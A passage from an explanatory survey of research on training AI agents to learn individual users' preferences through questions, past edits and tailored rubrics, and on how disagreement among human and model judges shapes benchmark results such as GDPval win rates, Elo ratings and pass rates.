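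The trained agent asked an average of 1.2 questions per session, up from 0.5. In a preliminary experiment without the bonuses and penalties, it asked 4.65, and only about half of them were good by the researchers' measure.

Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked with three agents on 100 tasks each. They gave the trained agent an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants judged the number about right in 79%. But training barely changed the share of problems it solved, which rose from 70% to 71%, and some participants complained of generic or excessive questions.

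The benefits carried over to eight preferences that were not used in training. Like the training preferences, these concerned the form of the agent's questions, such as avoiding commas or including a joke. An agent that has learned to ask the auditor short questions may therefore still deliver her work in a form she doesn't want, such as a dashboard.

### Learning from past work

People may forget to state a preference or get tired of repeating it, but their past work can reveal it. If the analyst replaces pasted numbers with formulas every month, the agent can learn to write formulas. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) measures success by total edit distance, the number of pieces of text the user added, removed or replaced to turn the agent's drafts into final versions, with lower totals being better. This measure can mislead, since fixing a disastrous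 error in one figure takes a single edit and restyling the headings takes dozens. It would also give a perfect score to a draft that a manager had no time to edit.

In *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a second model analyzes a software developer's past sessions. It stores the sessions, an analysis of each one and an overall profile of the developer, and the coding agent can consult this second model during later work. The information reaches the coding agent as text, so the reward and the agent's parameters stay the same. The researchers tested the method with simulated developers whose profiles came from 453 real sessions. The agent solved 59.7% of the tasks, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary agent. A task counted as solved if the code passed its unit tests, so the result is mainly evidence that the agent recovered missing information, not that it chose well among acceptable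 repairs.

Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks and fully or partly accepted 86% of its 174 suggestions. This is encouraging evidence from real users, but some suggestions, such as adding tests for a new function, would suit most developers regardless of their past sessions.

Old records also become misleading when preferences change. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 people who asked a robot to fetch or put away objects at home and in the office. The agents learned each person's preferences and took a test. The preferences then changed, and the agents had a chance to learn the new ones before a second test.

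| Agent | Success with original preferences | Success with changed preferences |
|---|---:|---:|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory, asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory, learns from corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask beforehand did worse than one with no memory. It stopped asking because its notes seemed to settle what each person wanted. In a separate test on online shopping, the same kind of agent did much better after the change than one without memory (56.0% against 27.0%), so stale notes don't always do this much harm.

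Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of errors. Suppose preferences change K times over T tasks and a share γ of the tasks is ambiguous. If the agent asks k questions about each ambiguous task, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers, the expected number of errors is at most proportional to

K + γT/mᵏ

Each change causes about one error, and each extra question divides the errors on ambiguous tasks by m. The bound assumes that the person corrects the first error after every change. The analyst would notice missing formulas within the month, but the auditor might not open her workbook for a year, and by then the agent would have made the same mistake twelve times.

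### Asking before acting

A question can give the agent information that isn't in any record, but answering takes the user's time. The benefit depends on how much the answer improves the result. Suppose the analyst, the manager and the auditor are equally likely to have requested the workbook. Without asking, the agent should deliver C, for an expected rating of 6.33. Asking who made the request can raise this to 9.67, a gain of 3.33 points. If the agent already knows that the request came from the manager or the auditor, C has an expected rating of 9, and asking raises this only to 9.5. The first question removes about 1.6 times as much uncertainty as the second (1.58 bits against 1) but raises the expected rating nearly seven times as much.

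This difference affects which reward to choose. *CLEAT* (2026) compares the outcomes of paired interactions to estimate how much a question improves the agent's work. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) supplements the reward for the final answer with one for the information a question provides. Rewarding information can teach an agent to ask useful questions, but it may also encourage questions whose answers hardly change the workbook.

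Users may not yet know what they prefer when an agent asks them. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents to ask questions before a long research task, treats the user's intent as complete and fixed throughout the conversation. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) found that this is often wrong. They asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. A manager who has never used a change log may similarly need to see how it explains a revised figure before she can say whether she wants one.

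*ACCORD* (2026) tests whether agents can handle such preferences, using simulated users who shop and book travel. For example, a user may want carbon-fibre plates in her running shoes only after the agent mentions that they exist. In shopping, the five models scored 0.71 to 0.84 out of 1 on firm preferences that users had not mentioned, but only 0.09 to 0.30 on preferences that formed during the conversation. Even the best model satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Instructing models to consider their uncertainty before each step did not consistently help. One older model, Llama 3.1 70B, asked so many questions that its completion rate for travel bookings fell from 96% to 23%. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

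Simulated users may also make these methods look better or worse than they are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, complained less when things went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulation underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. A real manager is also likely to be less patient with an agent's questions than a simulated user is.

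### Offering several results

The agent can also produce several acceptable results and let the person choose. It then needs no information about her preferences in advance, and she can react to actual workbooks instead of abstract questions. To train an agent for this, a developer could reward the whole set by the value of the result she picks:

R(S) = the highest u(y) among the results y in the set S

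Adding a second copy of A doesn't change this reward, but adding C raises it by five points when the user is the auditor. This reward therefore favors keeping the variety that pass-or-fail training tends to remove.

This reward assumes that people recognise the best option when they see it. Saracay and colleagues tested this with simulated shoppers whose preferences develop during the conversation. An agent could talk with the shopper for up to five turns and then recommend five items, from which the shopper chose one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 94.3% accuracy when it had a complete list of preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of conversations ended with the right choice when the preferences developed along the way. In some of the failures, the agent recommended the right item but had described it badly or had not taught the shopper enough to recognise it. Similarly, an analyst who compares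 A and C might choose C for its tidy log and discover only next month that she has to start again.

Reading three workbooks every month is also a burden, so the agent should usually remember an earlier choice and offer alternatives again only when something has changed. If the file is shared, whoever picks a workbook also picks it for everyone else. The manager, for example, would choose the dashboard, which the auditor rates at 4.

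### From a conversation to a rubric

Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, combine questions with a rubric written for one person and one task, where the fixed rubrics used in training apply the same weights to everyone. Their system has a stakeholder, a manager and one or more workers. The manager here is a language model. It works in four steps:

1. The manager reads the task and asks the stakeholder a few questions about priorities and constraints.
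2. It turns the answers into a rubric.
3. The workers receive the rubric as part of their instructions and produce several results.
4. A program or a model scores each result on each criterion from 0 to 1, and the system delivers the result with the highest weighted total.

The stakeholder can read the rubric and change it before the work starts. In the workbook example, replacing the analyst's weights with the auditor's would change the delivered workbook from A to C. The method doesn't require retraining the workers, so it also suits models that a company can use but not modify.

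The manager does need training, which has two stages. In the first, it imitates conversations and rubrics written by a larger model. In the second, it proposes several rubrics for each task, and a worker produces a result from each. An expert-written "gold" rubric for the task stands in for the stakeholder's true preferences. The reward for a proposed rubric is the gold rubric's score for the worker's result, minus penalties for computation and for questions. The manager is therefore rewarded for rubrics that lead to good work, even if their wording differs from the experts'. The training algorithm is closely related to GRPO.

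The penalty for questions is a fixed multiple of

log(1 + 0.1·n_easy + 0.5·n_medium + n_hard) / log 16

where each n is the number of questions at that level of difficulty. One hard question and ten easy ones both cost 0.25. Because of the logarithm, each further question costs less than the one before, and the fifteenth hard question adds only 0.02. A busy person might well mind the fifteenth more than the first.

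Masters and colleagues used 219 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work with files such as spreadsheets and reports. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as the manager on 175 tasks and tested it on the other 44, with GPT-5 as the worker. The table gives average scores out of 1 under the gold rubric.

| Guidance for the worker | One attempt | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
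| Rubric from the manager after imitation | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Rubric from the manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Gold rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With eight attempts, the fully trained manager achieved about 70% of the improvement possible with the gold rubric. Most of this came from selecting among attempts, since the gain with one attempt was only 0.04. Reinforcement learning beat imitation on average, but it did better on only 22 tasks and worse on 19.

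The researchers also measured how closely each rubric's ranking of eight results matched the gold rubric's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An untrained manager that asked no questions scored 0.80, the manager trained by imitation scored 0.81, and the fully trained one scored 0.87. Rankings improved most for legal and communication tasks, barely changed for data analysis and got slightly worse for operational tasks. The monthly sales workbook is closer to data analysis than to legal work, so it may benefit less.

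These comparisons don't show how much the questions contributed, because no trained manager worked without them. Some of the gain may come from learning to write better rubrics from the task description alone.

### One stakeholder at a time

Masters and colleagues assume that the stakeholder's preferences are complete (she can compare any two results) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). The analyst, the manager and the auditor each have such preferences, so the system could write a rubric for each of them.

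The majority preferences of the three as a group form a cycle, which no rubric can reproduce. If the system treated "the finance team" as one stakeholder, the rubric would depend on who answered the questions or on how the manager combined their answers. The company would first have to choose a rule for combining them.

A single person may also have incomplete preferences. The auditor, for example, may not know how much readability she would give up for a more detailed log. The manager model would still have to write down two weights, and those numbers could look more certain than her answers.

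The experiments don't test conflict between people, because a model generates the stakeholder's answers from a single gold rubric for each task. When two experts annotated the same 20 tasks, their weights differed by an average of 3.2 points, and a senior annotator settled the disagreements. This gave the manager a clear target but removed any lasting difference between the experts before training began.

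## How disagreement changes what evaluations measure

After training an agent, a developer has to find out whether its work has improved. For office work, this usually means asking people, or models in their place, to judge the results. When the judges' preferences differ, the agent's score depends on who the judges are and how the developer counts their disagreements.

### Expert comparisons

Masters and colleagues took their tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that relies on expert judgment. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as accountant, nurse practitioner and film editor. Each task has a request, a deliverable that an experienced professional produced, and often reference files. OpenAI, which built the benchmark, published 220 of the tasks.

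Experts from the task's occupation score an agent by reading the request and comparing two unlabelled deliverables, one from the agent and one from the professional. They pick the better one or declare a tie, and explain their choice. In the main experiment, each model attempted every public task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Each comparison took over an hour. Graders rated 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as at least as good as the professional's. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's output sometimes included its own name.

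Patwardhan and colleagues code a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the agent's deliverable, 0 if she prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same deliverable, their agreement is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Opposite choices count as no agreement, and a tie paired with a win or a loss counts as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between human graders and an automated grader based on GPT-5. Both figures leave out 12 tasks that the automated grader could not handle reliably.

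The half credit makes these figures harder to interpret. An agreement of 71% would mean that two graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time if nobody declared a tie, but only 42% of the time if every disagreement involved a tie. A grader who called everything a tie would score at least 50%.

Unclear instructions probably don't explain most of the disagreement, since graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work the experts could easily distinguish from a professional's. As agents improve, more comparisons will be between two acceptable results, and graders may well agree less often.

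Many comparisons in 2025 were already between acceptable results. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's and asked other experts how bad they were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", nearly half described the work as usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. Losing a comparison is therefore poor evidence that a result fails its requirements.

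### Rubrics and ratings in place of experts

Hour-long comparisons are expensive, so many developers now score GDPval in other ways. OpenAI used to run its automated grader for outside researchers but no longer accepts their requests, according to EvalScope's *GDPval*, a guide to running the benchmark. The guide still treats expert comparison as the standard and calls scores from model judges rough, unofficial estimates.

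The public tasks come with weighted rubrics, which can be used to score a deliverable without comparing it to another. In EnvCommons' *GDPVal*, a version of the benchmark for testing agents, a language model scores each deliverable on 30 to 56 criteria. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* also reports rubric scores instead of win rates, for 201 of the 220 public tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 91.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1. These scores measure how well the work met the criteria, but experts might still prefer the professional's version most of the time.

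Rubrics can also weight a quality differently than experts do. In the 2025 comparisons, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, but only 4.2% of the rubric criteria concern visual quality or layout, while 86.6% concern coverage of the required content. If all criteria counted equally, a 13-point improvement in layout would add about a tenth as much to the score as a 6-point improvement in coverage. Giving some criteria more points than others can offset some of this imbalance. For example, the rubric for one auditing task gives five points for overall formatting and style and one for naming the first worksheet correctly.

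Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* keeps the blind comparisons but rates agents relative to a model instead of a professional. It converts the results into Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. With the usual scale, the probability that an agent wins is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is its lead in rating points. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late 2026 with 1866, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model. The next two models were within ten points of it, and each rating was uncertain by about 25 points, so their order is not settled.

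Like any Bradley–Terry score, an Elo rating can't represent a cycle. Three agents that always produced A, B and C respectively would get the same rating if equal numbers of analysts, managers and auditors judged them. The ratings also don't show how the leading agents compare with a professional, since the agent with the highest rating could still lose most comparisons with human work.

### Why 71% is not the ceiling

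Patwardhan and colleagues describe their automated grader as only 5 points below human agreement, which is 71%. A grader could exceed that figure, because it measures how well one person's verdict predicts another's, and a grader that predicts the majority view can match individual verdicts more often.

To see how much better, suppose there are only two possible verdicts and graders judge independently. For a given comparison, let p be the share of graders who would choose the majority verdict, so p is at least 0.5. Two randomly chosen graders agree with probability

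p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor that always names the majority verdict matches a random grader with probability p. Writing x = 2p − 1 for the majority's lead, which lies between 0 and 1, gives

- agreement between two graders = (1 + x²)/2
- agreement between the predictor and a grader = (1 + x)/2

If graders agree 71% of the time across all comparisons, the average of x² is 0.42. The predictor's score depends on the average of x, which has a lower and an upper limit.

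Since x is between 0 and 1, it is at least x², so its average is at least 0.42 and the predictor's score is at least (1 + 0.42)/2 = 71%. The score is exactly 71% if graders are unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, where any prediction matches only half of them.

The average of x also can't exceed the square root of the average of x², because the average of x² minus the square of the average of x is a variance, which can't be negative. The square root of 0.42 is about 0.648, so the predictor's score is at most (1 + 0.648)/2, or about 82.4%. It reaches this maximum if every comparison splits graders 82.4% to 17.6%.

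Ties don't change the range. GDPval's half credit is the same as averaging agreement on two yes-or-no questions: whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, and whether it is strictly better. The same argument applies to each question, so a predictor that gives the majority's answer to both also scores between 71% and 82.4%.

This calculation is still idealised. Real graders may not judge independently, and they may differ in ways that depend on who graded which task. A real automated grader also doesn't know the majority verdict, and three graders per deliverable are too few to establish it reliably. Even so, the calculation shows that the automated grader could be anywhere from about 5 to 16 points short of the best possible score. Developers would need many more verdicts on each deliverable to narrow that range.

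Maximizing an automated grader's agreement with people is also a questionable goal. If 60% of human graders prefer the agent's work on every task, an automated grader that always picks the majority verdict gives the agent a 100% win rate. It agrees with people more often than a grader that reproduces the 60–40 split, but its win rate is much less accurate.

### Who sits on the panel

In the workbook example, the analyst and the auditor prefer live formulas (A) to the dashboard (B), and the manager prefers B. Suppose one agent always produces A, another always produces B, and everyone with the same job has the same preference. Which agent the evaluation favors then depends on whom the developer asks, even though the agents' work stays the same.

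| Panel | Judgments for A over B | Chance that two judges agree |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal numbers of analysts, managers and auditors | 67% | 56% |
| One analyst and one auditor for every six managers | 25% | 63% |
| Managers only | 0% | 100% |

The last column assumes a large panel in the given proportions. The first agent wins on the equal panel with two thirds of the judgments, but gets only two of the eight judgments on a panel of one analyst, six managers and one auditor. Adding more judges in the same proportions would make either figure more precise but would not reduce the difference between them.

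Agreement is no guide to which panel is right. It is highest when the developer asks only managers, because nobody is left to object.

GDPval's graders work in the occupation that each task comes from. This makes sense for judging competence, since an accountant is more likely than a salesperson to notice an error in an audit sample. But the people who receive the work often have other jobs. An accountant's report may go to a manager who wants one page and a lawyer who wants every assumption in writing. The 71% agreement rate therefore measures agreement only among people in the same occupation, and a panel that included the recipients might agree less.

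### Judges that disagree with themselves

Judgments may differ because a judge is inconsistent. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *WITNESSGYM*. They had a coding agent insert bugs into six Java projects so they could check whether other agents can write a test that exposes each bug. To find out whether the inserted bugs looked realistic, they mixed 700 of the changes that introduced them with 700 changes based on real historical bugs, then asked GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 where each change came from. Each model judged every change three times, with no memory of its earlier answers.

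| Result | GPT-5.6-Terra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same answer on two attempts | 60.6% | 58.7% |
| Changes with mixed answers over three attempts | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Same choice after swapping positions | 68.4% | 64.3% |
| Correct answers on single changes | 51.7% | 52.1% |

Two coin tosses would match half the time, so the models were only slightly more consistent than chance. The third row comes from a separate test, in which each model compared an inserted bug with a historical one and chose the more realistic. Each model judged every pair in both orders. When a model chose a different bug after the order was switched, it had more often picked the one on the left both times than the one on the right. This was true of 131 of GPT-5.6-Terra's 221 reversals and 158 of Claude's 250.

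The question had a correct answer and each model disagreed only with itself, so none of this inconsistency reflects preference conflict. The question was also unusually hard for the models, as their accuracy shows. When Qi and colleagues added conspicuous oddities to some of the inserted bugs, the models identified the historical bug 92.0% and 84.5% of the time. A judge that is inconsistent about nearly indistinguishable changes may be quite consistent about whether a workbook contains formulas.

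Asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer helps only if the judge already tends toward the right answer. Majority votes over the three attempts would have been correct for 53.9% and 53.6% of the changes, about two percentage points better than single answers. When a model chooses between two good workbooks, repeated questions can show which one it usually prefers, but that preference may not match anyone's in the company.

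Qi and colleagues warn that their overall result does not imply stable decisions about individual changes. The same caution applies to GDPval's human graders, who disagreed 29% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from graders changing their own minds, which can be detected only by having the same graders judge the same work again.

### One average

A single win rate is the simplest way to report an evaluation and is easy to compare across agents, but it hides which evaluators preferred which output. A 50% win rate between two workbooks can come from evaluators who are indifferent, who waver, or who form two opposed camps.

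Even a single average requires deciding how to count ties. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a combined rate of wins and ties. The two can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent wins 45% of its comparisons with a professional's work, ties 5% and loses 50%, while another wins 40%, ties 20% and loses 40%. The first has the higher win rate, but the second has the higher combined rate, at 60% compared with 50%.

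An average also gives every loss the same weight. About 3% of GPT-5's rated failures were catastrophic, meaning that using the work, such as a wrong diagnosis, could have done serious harm. In a win rate, one of these failures counts the same as a report that was slightly less detailed than the professional's.

### Results by stakeholder group

Separate results for analysts, managers and auditors would show that A beats B with analysts and auditors but loses with managers. A company could then apply its own weights without repeating the evaluation. If most of its readers are managers, it could choose B even though A won on a panel that weighted the three groups equally.

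This works only if the groups judge the same results. Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates by sector and occupation, but different occupations grade different tasks. An agent could score lower in one occupation because the graders are stricter, the tasks are harder or the agent is worse at that kind of work. The public set also has only five tasks per occupation. With nine comparisons per task, a model's score in one occupation is based on 45 judgments, but one unusual task can shift a fifth of them.

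Group results hide disagreement within each group. An analyst who builds workbooks and one who only reads them may want different things, and the average of their preferences would suit neither. Dividing the judges into more groups would reveal this, but each group would need enough judges to distinguish a real difference from chance.

### The full distribution

A developer can also publish every judgment, or at least how the judges split on each task. Suppose two agents each win half their comparisons. One wins unanimously on half the tasks and loses unanimously on the rest, while the other divides the judges evenly on every task. The first probably has gaps in its skills that further training could fill. The second may produce acceptable work that only some people like.

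Even with a full list of verdicts, readers can't tell why the judges disagreed unless the list records each judge's job and includes repeated judgments. They also can't tell how much the judges care unless the judges rate the size of the difference. A long list is also harder to act on. A manager choosing between two agents still has to decide whose judgments matter, although the list lets her see that she is making that decision.

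### Comparison with human work

Some developers compare an agent's score with the score the same judges give human work. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that projects had previously merged. If they accepted 34% of an agent's changes, its acceptance rate would be half the human rate, and it would be misleading to treat the other 66% of its changes as failures of the agent.

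This correction assumes that the judges are equally harsh on people and agents, and it depends on an uncertain human baseline. METR's range for that baseline is 54% to 80%, so the agent's corrected score could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The corrected score also doesn't show that the maintainers would still send back two thirds of the agent's changes.

Each judgment in GDPval compares an agent's work with a human professional's, so the result depends on which human work is used. An agent that made workbook B would win a third of the equal panel's judgments if the professional had made A, but two thirds if the professional had made C. An agent can therefore seem better or worse than a human expert because of which acceptable choice the expert happened to make. Using several professionals' deliverables for each task would make the comparison depend less on one person's habits.

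### What a pass rate still measures

A pass rate avoids many of these problems because it measures whether work meets requirements the stakeholders agree on. The analyst, the manager and the auditor all need the totals to match the source files. A preference comparison between two workbooks with wrong totals still produces a winner, even though none of them can use either workbook.

Qi and colleagues count a coding agent as successful only if its test compiles and exposes the inserted bug without any change to the program. The best of six agents, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded in 68.9% of cases. This score comes from running the code, so inconsistent verdicts from the two models that judged realism do not affect it.

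A rubric score can hide failures that a pass rate would show. Claude Opus 5 averaged 58.5 on the APEX-Agents test but passed only 42.7% of the tasks. Partial credit helps a developer see progress, but a company may be unable to use a report that meets only most of its requirements. Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule in a test of legal work, giving no credit to a document that contains a material invented claim, even if the document meets every criterion in the rubric.

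Reporting the pass rate alongside preferences shows what kind of improvement an agent needs. Suppose one agent passes 60% of tasks and, when it passes, wins 60% of comparisons with a professional. Another passes 95% and wins 45% of those comparisons. If failed work always loses, their overall win rates are 36% and 43%. The second agent scores higher because it is more reliable, although judges like its acceptable work less. A company that can cheaply detect failures and redo the work might reasonably prefer the first.

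The pass rate is only as accurate as the verifier's tests, which may be flawed. It also can't distinguish an agent that always produces solution A from one that always produces B or C.
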